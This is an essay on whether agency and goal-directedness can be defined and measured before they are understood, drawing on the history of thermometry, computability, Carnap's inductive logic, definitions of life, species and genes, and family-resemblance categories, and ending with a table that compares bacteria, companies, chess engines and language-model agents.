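To put numbers on a thermoscope, instrument makers needed fixed points, things that are always equally warm. They tried blood, melting butter and deep cellars before settling on freezing and boiling water. A fixed point can be tested with a thermoscope that has no numbers, by checking whether the liquid reaches the same mark each time. Boiling water did poorly on this test because its temperature varies with the air pressure and the vessel. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan naturalist, heated water purged of air to 112°C before it boiled. In the 1770s, a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam above the water, because its temperature was steadier.

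Even with the same fixed points, thermometers disagreed in between. Lecture notes from NYU on Chang's book compare three thermometers, each marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling with equal divisions between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids expands evenly as it gets warmer. To find out which, we would have to compare each one's expansion with the true temperature, which we can only measure with a thermometer. De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees, which should give 50. A mercury thermometer came closest to reading 50. But his method assumed that it takes as much heat to warm water from 0 to 50 as from 50 to 100, and nobody could check this without a thermometer they already trusted.

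In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. Whatever temperature is, one body can't have two temperatures at once, so thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Regnault made mercury thermometers from different kinds of glass and found that they differed by several degrees when very hot. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. He had found a serious fault in the mercury thermometer without knowing any true temperatures. This didn't prove that air was right, because, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out, one could always think of something else to vary. Scientists eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough to continue. The NYU notes add that Regnault hadn't shown that air expands evenly, and that his tests went no higher than about 340 degrees.

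William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, looked for a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of an ideal heat engine, whose efficiency depends only on the two temperatures it works between. On the scale Thomson adopted in the 1850s, the ratio of the hotter temperature to the colder one equals the ratio of the heat the engine takes in to the heat it gives out. If an ideal engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the ratio is 4 to 3, so if the colder temperature is 300 degrees above absolute zero, the hotter one is 400.

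Thomson had proposed a different scale in 1848 that was also independent of any substance. In modern terms, it is the logarithm of the later scale and has no lowest point. He replaced it partly because the later scale almost matched the air thermometers that physicists already used. The theory of heat engines had greatly narrowed the choice of scale, but similarity to the old concept helped to settle it.

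Nobody can build an ideal engine, so someone still had to connect the scale to real instruments. Thomson and James Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured how much their temperature changed. An ideal gas's temperature would not change, so they could use the result to calculate how far a real air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. They had to measure the change with ordinary thermometers, the instruments they hoped to correct, but this was acceptable because the corrections turned out to be small. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which scientists begin with an imperfect standard, use it to develop a theory, and then use the theory to improve the standard.

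This suggests that we can measure something before we can define it. Physicists used thermometers of uncertain accuracy to discover the laws they later used to define temperature, and steam engines had been running for over a century before Kelvin proposed an absolute temperature scale in 1848. We could apply Regnault's test to existing measures of goal-directedness. For example, we could describe the same robot's surroundings in more or less detail and check whether a measure gives roughly the same score each time. If the score changed a lot, we would know the measure was faulty without agreeing on what goal-directedness is.

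The comparison with thermometers is encouraging only up to a point. The thermometers in the table give different numbers, but they agree about which of two baths is warmer. The behavioural and causal tests of agency don't always rank things the same way, since the reflex mouse ties with the learner on one test and fails the other. And a bad thermometer rarely did more than waste a physicist's time, whereas MIRI's researchers worry that one misjudged AI system could leave nobody able to improve the measurement.

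### What a person with a pencil can do

Computability became exact much faster than temperature did, and almost entirely by thinking. In the 1920s, David Hilbert and his colleagues asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given formula of logic is valid. Mathematicians had recognized procedures for centuries without defining them, because anyone can follow a particular one, such as Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, and see that it works. But to prove that *no* procedure can do something, we have to say what all possible procedures have in common.

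In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations, and that year Alan Turing asked what such a person could do. He works through it as follows:

1. **Symbols.** The person writes on squared paper, which might as well be a long tape, using a limited number of symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would look almost the same.
2. **Attention.** The person can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. We can't tell by looking whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, and have to count the digits.
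3. **States of mind.** The person has a limited number of relevant states of mind. They could even stop for lunch and leave a note saying how to go on.
4. **Steps.** At each step, the symbols in view and the state of mind determine what the person writes, where they look next, and what state of mind they enter.

A simple machine with a tape and a table of rules can do all of this. Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, and the machine has to add one. It starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, leaving 1100, which is twelve. Turing argued that machines of this kind can do anything a person can do by following rules, and proved that none of them can solve Hilbert's problem.

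The American logician Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier with a different definition, based on a notation for building functions out of other functions. Kurt Gödel had proposed another definition in 1934, based on systems of equations and developed from a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand. Church and his student Stephen Kleene showed that Church's and Gödel's definitions cover exactly the same functions, and Turing showed that his own definition is equivalent to Church's. Emil Post independently described a worker who follows rules along a row of boxes, much like Turing's machine.

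The agreement was persuasive because the definitions looked so different. If each had captured only part of what people can calculate, they would probably have captured different parts. But agreement alone isn't conclusive, because several definitions can share the same mistake, as the logician Georg Kreisel later pointed out. Gödel had been dissatisfied with Church's proposal, but Turing's analysis convinced him because it began with what a person does when calculating. Nobody can strictly prove that an exact definition matches an informal idea, but in ninety years nobody has found a calculation that a person could do by following rules and a Turing machine could not.

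MIRI's argument that checking a system's goals requires a definition is stronger when the aim is to prove a negative. A proof that a system has no dangerous goal has to cover every form such a goal could take, so it does require a definition. Someone who needs only good evidence can work with much less.

Computability has a sharp boundary and doesn't depend on who describes the system, but it is much less useful for making exact predictions. Its definition puts no limit on time or paper, so some functions count as computable even though no machine could calculate them before the Sun burned out. A definition of agency could be just as precise and still not let us predict what a particular machine will do.

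### How strongly does the evidence support it?

Carnap's own largest explication had more mixed results. He wanted to use probability to make exact what scientists mean when they say that evidence confirms a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that he came to distinguish two senses of the word. Evidence may make a hypothesis likely, or it may only make it more likely than before. A test result that raises the probability of a rare illness from 0.001 to 0.02 confirms the illness only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that some plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap could explain why, since some of the principles are true only in one sense and some only in the other. The encyclopedia counts this as a success story.

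He also hoped to say how strongly a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis. The project stalled there, or at least failed to produce a unique answer. In 1950, he aimed to define a single correct measure. In 1952, in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods*, he described an infinite family of them. Suppose that we draw balls from an urn, putting each one back, and sort them into *k* kinds. If *n_i* of the first *n* balls were of kind *i*, the probability that the next one will be of that kind is

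(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The number λ is the weight we give to the idea that all kinds are equally likely before we see any evidence. Suppose 8 of the first 10 balls are black and we distinguish only black balls from others, so that *k* is 2.

- λ = 0: 8/10 = 0.80
- λ = 2: (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75
- λ = 10: (8 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 0.65

Each method gives an exact answer, but the ordinary idea of evidence doesn't determine which to use. We can rule out λ = 0, because a single black ball would make us certain that the next one will be black, and an infinite λ, because we would never learn anything from the draws. A great many methods remain between these extremes. The answer also depends on how we sort the balls. If we count white and red as separate kinds, *k* is 3, and with λ = 2 the probability of black falls from 0.75 to about 0.72. So the result depends on the observer's choice of λ and of kinds,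 although anyone who makes the same choices will get the same number.

The choice matters less as evidence accumulates. After 800 black balls in 1,000 draws, all three methods give about 0.80. People who use different values of λ will therefore agree about urns they have drawn from many times and disagree about new ones. The penalty for describing a goal in Kosoy's measure behaves the same way. The choice still matters for AI safety, where the important cases are often ones nobody has seen before.

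Patrick Maher, a philosopher who continued Carnap's project, doesn't accept that this is a failure. In *A Conception of Inductive Logic*, he treats the exact measure as stipulated and argues that the usual charge of arbitrariness therefore doesn't apply. He is right that a stipulation can't be false, but two people who stipulate different values of λ will still bet differently on the next ball.

### Changing the subject

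In 1963 the philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication doesn't solve the problem it starts with. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. To give exact rules for a scientific concept, he wrote, "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". Pinder quotes Strawson's example of a thing that feels warm to one man and cold to another. We may wonder whether it is really warm, cold or neither, and measuring its temperature doesn't answer that question.

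Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007) points out in *Explication Defended* that the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas some philosophical problems are about the ordinary concept itself.

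Maher argues that an exact concept can help us with the original question. It may show that the question was incomplete, and if the exact concept has matched the ordinary one in other cases, it will probably match in this one too. We can also translate a proof about the exact concept back into ordinary language and see whether we still find it convincing. Schroeder and Preston (2019) object in *Explication, Description and Enlightenment* that if the two concepts differ a lot, a proof about the new one tells us little about the old one, and if they hardly differ, we could have argued directly in ordinary terms. This objection seems too quick, because we accept the proof that no mechanical procedure solves Hilbert's problem as a proof about procedures in the ordinary sense, and nobody found it before there was an exact concept to reason with.

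Strawson's objection matters little to an engineer who wants to know whether a robot will force a locked gate. The engineer can use whatever concept predicts this best, whether or not it matches the ordinary meaning of "goal". The objection matters more for arguments about AI that change concepts halfway through. Someone might argue that advanced AI systems will have goals in the ordinary sense, and then draw conclusions from a theorem about goals in some technical sense. Those conclusions would follow only if the two senses matched in the cases that matter.

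Schroeder and Preston also defend vague concepts against the demand that they settle every imaginable case. If a machine made two exact copies of a person, we wouldn't know which was the original person. This doesn't show that our concept of personal identity is defective, because the concept suits the circumstances we live in. The same may be true of agency as we apply it to people and cats. But the copying machine is imaginary, whereas companies are already building AI systems unlike anything the concept of an agent developed to describe.

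### Could we work out agency by thinking?

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends his hope for a theory of agency as exact as the theory of computation. He argues that agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, tries to understand something in the real world, unlike pure mathematics, but doesn't need as many experiments as ordinary science. Agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a thing is made of. The powerful agents that worry him don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. He thinks researchers already have enough experience of agents and mainly need to understand it better.

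Altair accepts that some experience is necessary. He thinks Archimedes couldn't have worked out the theory of computation, even though he could watch people calculate, because nothing in his life would have suggested the right ideas to him. But people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have done so without knowing anything about transistors. Theorists also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

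Some of his other examples support his case less well. He writes that Turing wanted to understand computation to build better computers, but Turing's 1936 paper was about Hilbert's problem. He also points out that nuclear physicists got their first reactions mostly right on the first try, but they had taken a great many measurements beforehand. Enrico Fermi's group built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite before the one that sustained a chain reaction in 1942.

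A reader replied that computation may be a one-off, because we remember the informal ideas that turned out to have an elegant mathematical form and forget the many that didn't. The reader quoted Conor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, who says that people did find a deep equivalence between definitions of computation, but that there may be nothing so unified to find in subjects such as consciousness. Assuming that agency is like computation therefore takes for granted what Altair needs to show. The reader also asked why a theory that does not cover humans or current AI systems should apply to future ones.

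Another commenter defended reasoning from first principles by listing successes such as Galileo's relativity, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. This commenter added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a low success rate can be worth accepting when the successes are so valuable. The first reader answered that those theories lasted only because scientists went on to test them. Altair said that by "experiments" he hadn't meant all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, but after more than three years' work he doesn't yet have a theory definite enough to test.

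The selection effect is a good reason not to treat computability as a typical case, but it doesn't show that agency is unlike computability. The most relevant evidence for that is whether independent definitions of agency agree. The definitions of computability were proved equivalent within about three years, whereas the measures of goal-directedness have not been. This makes it less likely that agency will turn out to be like computability. It is much weaker evidence against agency being like temperature, since thermometers gave different readings for far longer before Thomson's theory showed which of them were nearly right. But that theory came out of generations of measurement, so it gives little support to the idea that we could work out agency mainly by thinking.

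## Life, species and the gene: research without an agreed definition

Computation has an exact definition in the Turing machine, but biologists have never agreed on what life, a species or a gene is. They have still worked out how cells copy DNA and how one species splits into two. If agency turns out to have no exact definition, biology is the obvious place to look for evidence that research can manage without one.

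Around 1992, twelve scientists advising NASA on the search for life beyond Earth decided they needed some idea of what they meant by life. Their discussions produced the working definition that life is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist on the panel, published it in 1994, and people have credited him with it since. In Mullen's interview *Forming a Definition for Life* (2013), Joyce points out that nobody voted on the definition and that NASA doesn't use it to choose projects.

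Older definitions of life include too much. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, note that metabolic definitions have trouble excluding fire, which takes in fuel and gives off waste, and that thermodynamic ones have trouble excluding crystals. The Darwinian definition excludes fire, because flames inherit nothing, but it has trouble including mules, which are plainly alive but can't take part in evolution because they are sterile.

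Joyce answers that "capable of evolution" describes a population or a whole ecology, never an individual. Cleland and Chyba had already objected that separating "life" from "living things" looks like an ad hoc way to save the definition. A mule and its shed hair come from the same evolving system, so we still need some other rule to say that only the mule is alive.

The other words in the definition are also hard to apply. By "self-sustaining", Joyce means that all the information needed for evolution is inside the system. A virus alone fails this test because it evolves only with the help of a host cell, but the virus and the cell together pass. The answer depends on where we draw the edge of the system, just as a thermostat counted as an agent only when taken together with its designers. Joyce's own laboratory has made a set of molecules that copy themselves and evolve, with all the necessary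 information inside the set. He hesitates to call it alive because it hasn't yet evolved any new functions, and he admits that he can't say how "capable" of evolution a system must be to meet the definition.

### Water before chemistry

Cleland and Chyba think that attempts to define life have come too early. Before anyone knew about molecules, someone trying to define water could only list observable properties, such as being wet, odourless, tasteless and good for quenching thirst. Someone else could offer a different list, and nothing could settle which properties were essential. Molecular theory settled the question by showing that water is H₂O, whether liquid, ice or steam, a discovery that more careful wording could not have produced.

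Cleland and Chyba argue that definitions work well for a word like "bachelor", whose meaning is set entirely by how people use it, but badly for natural kinds, categories whose membership depends on nature rather than human convention. They therefore recommend trying to make living systems in the laboratory and looking for them on other planets, in the hope that a theory of life will follow.

They concede that life may not be a natural kind, in which case its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. Their example of jade illustrates another possibility. People used the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, until chemical analysis showed that they were different. A later theory might find that all the examples of agency are one kind of thing, as with water, or several, as with jade, or agency might not be a natural kind at all. We can't tell which to expect from the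 definitions we argue about now.

### Is a definition any use?

Szostak (2012), a biologist who studies how chemistry turned into biology at the origin of life, goes further in *Attempts to Define Life Do Not Help to Understand the Origin of Life*. He thinks that any line drawn across that process is arbitrary. Cells with genes that gave them an advantage certainly evolved in Darwin's sense. Before them there were probably simpler cells whose genetic molecules copied themselves but did nothing useful for the cell. Before those, there may have been bare molecules copying themselves in solution, with the easiest to copy becoming the most common. Even the first chains to form would have favoured some sequences over others. Picking the step at which evolution started would not explain how any of the steps happened.

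This is convincing for Szostak's own question, because he can describe each step in chemical terms without using the word "life". It is less convincing for someone designing a probe, who has to decide what to look for.

The philosopher Edouard Machery, in *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless. He thinks it is impossible to define the everyday concept. Psychologists have found that people classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than odd ones, which is hard to explain if they are using a definition. The leading theories hold that people compare a thing with a typical case or with remembered examples, or look for the category that best explains its features. None of these methods requires a property that every member shares.

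Machery thinks that life can be defined as a scientific concept, but that researchers in too many sciences need a definition, for different purposes. Researchers on the origin of life need an undemanding definition that covers things simpler than cells. People who claim that some computer programs are alive need a demanding one, or their claim won't be impressive. A definition that requires evolution works for a chemist who can watch molecules evolve in a flask, but not for a spacecraft on Mars, which can't wait for evolution. Machery adds that even an agreed definition might not give a sharp boundary. If we define a "flog" as anything blue and square, a turquoise square is still a doubtful case.

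He makes a good case against a single definition for every science, but one of his own examples suggests that a definition can be useful within one science. The Darwinian definition gave chemists trying to make self-copying molecules a definite target, whether or not it covers mules. They concluded from it that the copying should be exponential. If one molecule doubles every hour and another every two hours, a single molecule of each kind becomes 1,024 and 32 after ten hours. The ratio keeps growing, so selection can act on the difference. If the first instead added two copies an hour and the second added one, the ratio would never go above two to one.

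### What the Viking landers found

In 1976, two NASA landers, Viking 1 and Viking 2, put a definition of life to a serious test by looking for microbes in the soil of Mars. One of their instruments, the labelled release experiment, added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to a soil sample. Any organism that consumed the nutrients would release radioactive gas, and soil at both landing sites did release it. Chemical reactions might do the same, so the landers also tested soil first heated to 160°C for three hours, which should kill microbes. That soil released no radioactive gas, while soil heated to about 50°C released less gas than unheated soil.

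Gilbert Levin, who designed the experiment, opens *The Viking Labeled Release Experiment and Life on Mars* with the complaint that the results satisfied every criterion set before the mission for detecting microbes. Levin was not a neutral judge, but Harold Klein, who led Viking's biology team, came close to agreeing. Klein wrote in 1978 that without the other instruments' results, scientists would almost certainly have taken these data as presumptive evidence of biology.

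The instrument that did most to change their minds heated soil to as much as 500°C and analysed the vapour for organic molecules, the carbon compounds that make up every known living thing. It found none that its operators attributed to Mars. *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis* (Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues, 2025) quotes Viking's project scientist as saying, "That's the ballgame. No organics. No life." Cleland and Chyba observe that nobody had intended this instrument to detect life, and that it became a life detector by default, based on a biochemical definition of life as something made of organic matter. The other instrument was based on a definition of life as something that metabolizes. The results conflicted, and the scientists had no agreed definition of life for deciding which to trust.

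The organic evidence later proved much weaker than it had seemed. The instrument could have missed about a million bacteria in a gram of soil. Then the Phoenix lander found that Martian soil contains about 0.5 per cent perchlorate, a salt that releases reactive oxygen when heated and so would have destroyed organic molecules in Viking's ovens.

Perchlorate also weakens the case for life. In *The Viking biology experiments on Mars revisited*, McKay, Quinn and Stoker (2025) explain that cosmic rays turn some of it into hypochlorite, a relative of household bleach, which can break down the nutrients and release the gas. Heat destroys hypochlorite. Soil stored in the dark inside a lander for 141 Martian days stopped reacting. Nobody has reproduced this with perchlorate in a laboratory, but McKay, Quinn and Stoker think it reasonable that hypochlorite would decay in storage. Benner and colleagues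 argue instead that the results fit microbes that store oxygen overnight, and invite others to rebut them. Drake reports in *Has NASA already found life on Mars?* (2026) that most experts think Viking found no definitive signs of life, and no later mission has landed on another world to look for living organisms.

Everyone in the Viking dispute would call an oxygen-storing microbe alive. They disagree about whether Martian soil contains any, and a definition of life would not have settled that. In 1976 the scientists did not know enough about Martian chemistry. Levin's article *I'm Convinced We Found Evidence of Life on Mars in the 1970s*, in Scientific American, reports several thousand trials of his method on Earth with no false results. But desert soils on Earth usually contain far less perchlorate than Martian soil, so those trials hardly tested the method on soil like that of Mars. Soares's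 warning that a rough test fails in strange cases fits Viking well, except that this failure needed no clever adversary and a better definition would not have prevented it.

### How many birds of paradise?

Definitions affect counts of species more directly. Ernst Mayr proposed the best-known definition in 1942. It says roughly that a species is a group of natural populations that can interbreed and are reproductively isolated from other such groups, so it doesn't apply to asexual organisms. In the 1980s, the ornithologist Joel Cracraft defended the phylogenetic concept, which defines a species as the smallest group of common descent that we can tell apart from others by some consistent feature. In 1997, Richard Mayden listed more than twenty species concepts.

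Ornithologists using Mayr's concept recognized about 40 species of birds of paradise. In 1992 Cracraft used the phylogenetic concept and counted about 90, because he separated populations that differ consistently in plumage even if they might interbreed. Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues compared many groups of organisms classified both ways, and reported in 2004 that the phylogenetic concept gave 48 per cent more species. When one species is split into several, each has a smaller population and range, so a change of definition can put more species on the endangered list without any change in the wild.

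The biologist Kevin de Queiroz has proposed a way to reconcile the concepts. He argues that they all treat a species as a *lineage*, a population or set of connected populations extended through time, that evolves separately from others. When a lineage splits in two, the branches may come to look different, lose the ability to interbreed and adapt to different surroundings, but these changes happen at different times and in no fixed order. Biologists who define species by different changes will agree before the split and long after it, but disagree in between. De Queiroz therefore makes separate evolution the only requirement and treats the other properties as evidence for it. On this view, Mayr's followers and Cracraft disagree about how much evidence is needed to show that two populations of birds have separated.

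De Queiroz's proposal is probably the closest biology has come to a single definition of species, but it gives up a sharp boundary. Populations on two islands may be separate for ten years or ten million, and the proposal doesn't specify how long they must be separate to count as two species. *Ensatina* salamanders live in a ring of populations around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed around most of the ring, but the two ends rarely do where they meet in the south. Further discoveries about these salamanders need not settle whether they are one species or two.

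### The gene comes apart

When the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, he deliberately left open what genes were made of. They were units for explaining the results of breeding. If two pea plants each carry one factor for tallness and one for shortness, and tallness dominates, a quarter of their offspring should be short. Gregor Mendel had counted 277 short plants among 1,064, or 26 per cent. Biologists could make this exact prediction without knowing what a gene was.

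For decades, geneticists assumed that one and the same unit did three things: it affected a trait, it mutated, and it passed whole from one chromosome to another when chromosomes exchanged sections, a process called recombination. In the 1950s the American biologist Seymour Benzer tested this with a virus that infects bacteria. Certain mutants of the virus could multiply in one strain of bacteria but not in another. Benzer used them in two ways:

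1. **Recombination.** He let two mutants multiply together in the first strain and transferred their offspring to the second. Only offspring that had recombined into a complete working version could multiply there, so he could detect extremely rare exchanges, and he found them taking place inside a single gene.
2. **Function.** He infected the second strain with both mutants at once. If their faults were in different working units, each virus supplied what the other lacked, and both multiplied. If the faults were in the same unit, neither did.

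Benzer's results split the gene into three units. He called the unit of function the *cistron*, the smallest unit of recombination the *recon* and the smallest unit of mutation the *muton*. A cistron is hundreds or thousands of DNA letters long, while the other two turned out to be single letters. Biologists kept the term *cistron* but have little use for the others now that they can refer to DNA letters directly.

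Defining a gene as the stretch of DNA that codes for one protein seemed workable until biologists found that cells cut up copies of a gene and join the pieces in different ways, and that genes can overlap. In 2007 the ENCODE project, which set out to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, reported on the first 1 per cent. It found that cells copy most of that DNA into RNA, much of it in overlapping pieces. In response, Mark Gerstein and colleagues redefined a gene as a union of sequences that code for a coherent set of functional products, which may overlap. If a cell makes one protein from segments A and B and another from B and C, the gene is A, B and C together. The definition excludes the switches that turn the gene on, and it groups proteins separately from RNA products.

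Someone still has to decide what counts as functional. Karola Stotz, Paul Griffiths and Rob Knight surveyed biologists at the University of Sydney and reported in 2004 that those in different fields seemed to think of genes differently. They called their evidence tentative, and a single university is a small sample. The finding fits the history, though, since a breeder following a trait and a biochemist following a protein have different reasons for calling two pieces of DNA the same gene.

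### Why some clusters are reliable

The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of *homeostatic property clusters*, for which species became the model case, explains how we can learn general things about species even if they have no essence. Tigers tend to have stripes and large canine teeth and to live alone. No single property is necessary, since a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, but certain mechanisms keep the properties together. Tigers interbreed, inherit their development from common ancestors and face similar pressures from their surroundings. Boyd holds that such a cluster, with its mechanisms, is a natural kind.

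The theory explains why kinds can have vague edges and still support reliable generalizations. When two populations stop interbreeding, the mechanism weakens gradually, so there may be no exact moment when one kind becomes two. But if a dose of sedative works on twenty tigers, we can expect it to work on the next, because whatever made the twenty alike acts on that one too. No comparable mechanism makes weeds alike, so a weedkiller that works on dandelions may do nothing to grass.

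Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen objected in 2005 that the theory overrates similarity. A caterpillar looks more like other caterpillars than like the butterfly it will become, and in many species males and females differ greatly. Biologists group them by ancestry and reproduction, however different they look. If a creature just like a tiger evolved from some other animal, it would not be a tiger. A defender can reply that the cluster may include conditional properties, such as having a mane if male, and that ancestry helps hold the cluster together. This reply saves the theory, but it makes ancestry the main basis for membership in a species, and species were supposed to be the theory's model case.

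Carl Craver raised a different problem in 2009. Where one mechanism ends and another begins may depend on what we want to explain. Someone studying tiger diseases may group tigers with leopards, because a virus infects the cells of both in the same way, while someone studying how tigers find mates will not. Boyd accepts that kinds are relative to the purposes of a field of study, but he can still insist that the purpose doesn't determine whether the sedative will work. Dennett said much the same about the intentional stance. Some philosophers treat agency as a cluster of this kind.

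### Which demands the biological concepts meet

| Concept | Sharp boundary | Observer independence | Uniqueness | Predictive exactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, as in the NASA panel's definition | No | Only once we fix the edge of the system | No | No |
| Species, as separately evolving lineages | No | Partly, since separation is a fact but how much is enough is not | Partly, if the rival concepts share this core | No |
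| Gene, as Gerstein and colleagues define it | No, because "functional" is a matter of judgement | Partly | No | Little by itself |
| Cistron | Nearly always | Yes, by Benzer's test | No, since it replaced only one sense of "gene" | Yes, about which mutants can help each other |

The cistron works best because Benzer defined it so narrowly. It applies to one question about pairs of mutants, and anyone with the right bacteria can check the answer. Mendel's ratios and the arithmetic of molecules that double at different speeds are exact in the same limited way. Biologists had no single definition that covered every use of "life" or "gene", but for much of their work they had exact concepts and models suited to particular questions.

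This counts against the premise that nobody can check a system's goals without first defining what a goal is. But someone still has to supply exact local concepts, so it doesn't justify leaving "goal" vague. The measures of goal-directedness from the fork in the corridor are candidates, but nobody has yet tested whether they can predict new results, as Benzer's test could for crosses he hadn't yet made. Benzer could also repeat a failed experiment the next day. The Viking scientists had a good local test too, but they had only a few scoops of soil and no second visit. The developers of a powerful AI system might be in a similar position if their tests were reliable only in conditions like those they had tried.

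## Bacteria, companies and software agents: agency as a cluster of properties

Biologists often work with families of related concepts, and many people suspect that "agent" names a family too. The idea owes most to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what all games have in common. Chess has a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Most games need more than one player, but the card game patience needs only one. Wittgenstein concluded that no single feature is shared by all games, and that they resemble each other as relatives do, when two cousins have the same nose and two others have the same walk.

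In *Family Resemblances* (1975), the psychologists Rosch and Mervis write this pattern as AB, BC, CD, DE, where each item shares a letter with a neighbour but no letter appears in all four. They tested whether everyday categories fit it, using six that included furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 items in each. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. An attribute was worth one point for every item in the category that had it, and an item's score was the sum of its attributes' points. If 12 of the 20 vehicles have wheels, for example, wheels add 12 points to the score of each of those vehicles.

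Other students had rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category. The scores matched these ratings closely, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, so a car is a typical vehicle largely because it shares many attributes with other vehicles. No category had more than one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and two had none. The only one for fruit was "you eat it", which also applies to bread.

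Audiences who heard about these results usually insisted that the members of each category must have many things in common, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that this is because people think of a category's best examples when they hear its name. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Something similar may happen with "agent", since the examples that come to mind are people and cats, which have much in common.

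### The number 8 and the number 34

Most people would probably call a cat a better example of an agent than a bacterium. That doesn't imply that agency comes in degrees or lacks an exact definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed this by repeating the standard experiments on typical and untypical examples and adding categories that do have exact definitions, such as even numbers. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, report that participants rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34 and were quicker to confirm that 8 is even. When asked directly, all of them said that a number is either even or not, but they still tended to call 8 the better example.

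These ratings reflect how people think about even numbers, not how even the numbers are, since 2 divides 34 as exactly as it divides 8. The result also weakens one of Machery's arguments against defining life, which relied on people classifying typical members of a category faster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a concept may have a core, which determines what falls under it, and a separate procedure for spotting examples quickly. For example, someone may know that a grandmother is the mother of a parent and still look for grey hair when picking one out in a crowd.

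Better evidence for blurred boundaries comes from asking people whether things belong to a category, instead of how typical they are. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students 540 such questions, then repeated them in a later session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends. According to a forum post, *Concepts Don’t Work That Way*, the students changed their minds about 22 per cent of the borderline items, compared with under 3 per cent of the clear ones. This is good evidence that furniture has no sharp boundary, because learning more about bookends wouldn't settle the matter. Such disagreement and wavering would be weaker evidence about a disease, because people may be unsure about a patient who definitely has it.

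### Five lists and four systems

Several authors have published lists of the properties that make something an agent, or more of one:

- **Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde**, in *Defining Agency* (2009), wrote about living things. Their agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and regulates that activity according to norms.
- **Richard Ngo**, in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), lists self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to distant effects, coherence and flexibility.
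- **Chan and colleagues**, in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), list goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct impact on the world, and underspecification, which means reaching a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Kasirzadeh and Gabriel**, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), list autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.
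- Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, organize tests of AI agents under environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent over time.

All five lists include something like pursuing a goal, though Barandiaran and colleagues describe it in terms of norms. Most include acting without step-by-step direction and having effects on the world. The four lists that deal with AI all allow for planning in some form. Only Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to produce its own boundary, and only Ngo requires it to understand that it is part of the world.

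Some of the agreement is only verbal. For Lassiter and Bent, autonomy means operating without human guidance. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), López-Díaz and Gershenson try to build a general theory of agency from biology, and they call a system autonomous if it keeps rebuilding the parts and processes it depends on. A bacterium is autonomous in both senses, but a program that runs unsupervised is autonomous only in the first.

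The table compares four systems on the main properties. The language model in the table runs as a software agent, with tools such as a web browser and a command line.

| Property | Bacterium climbing a chemical gradient | Company | Chess engine | Language model as software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself | Yes | Partly, with help from the law | No | No |
| Pursues a goal | Yes | Yes, often several at odds | Yes | Yes, during a task |
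| Compares plans before acting | No | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Models its surroundings | Barely | Yes | Only the board | Yes, with gaps |
| Affects the world without a person's approval | Yes | No, since it acts through people | No, beyond naming a move | As far as its permissions allow |
| Keeps to a goal over time | Only while it senses the gradient | For years | For one game | Until the task ends or it loses track |
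| Copes with many kinds of task | No | Yes | No | Yes |

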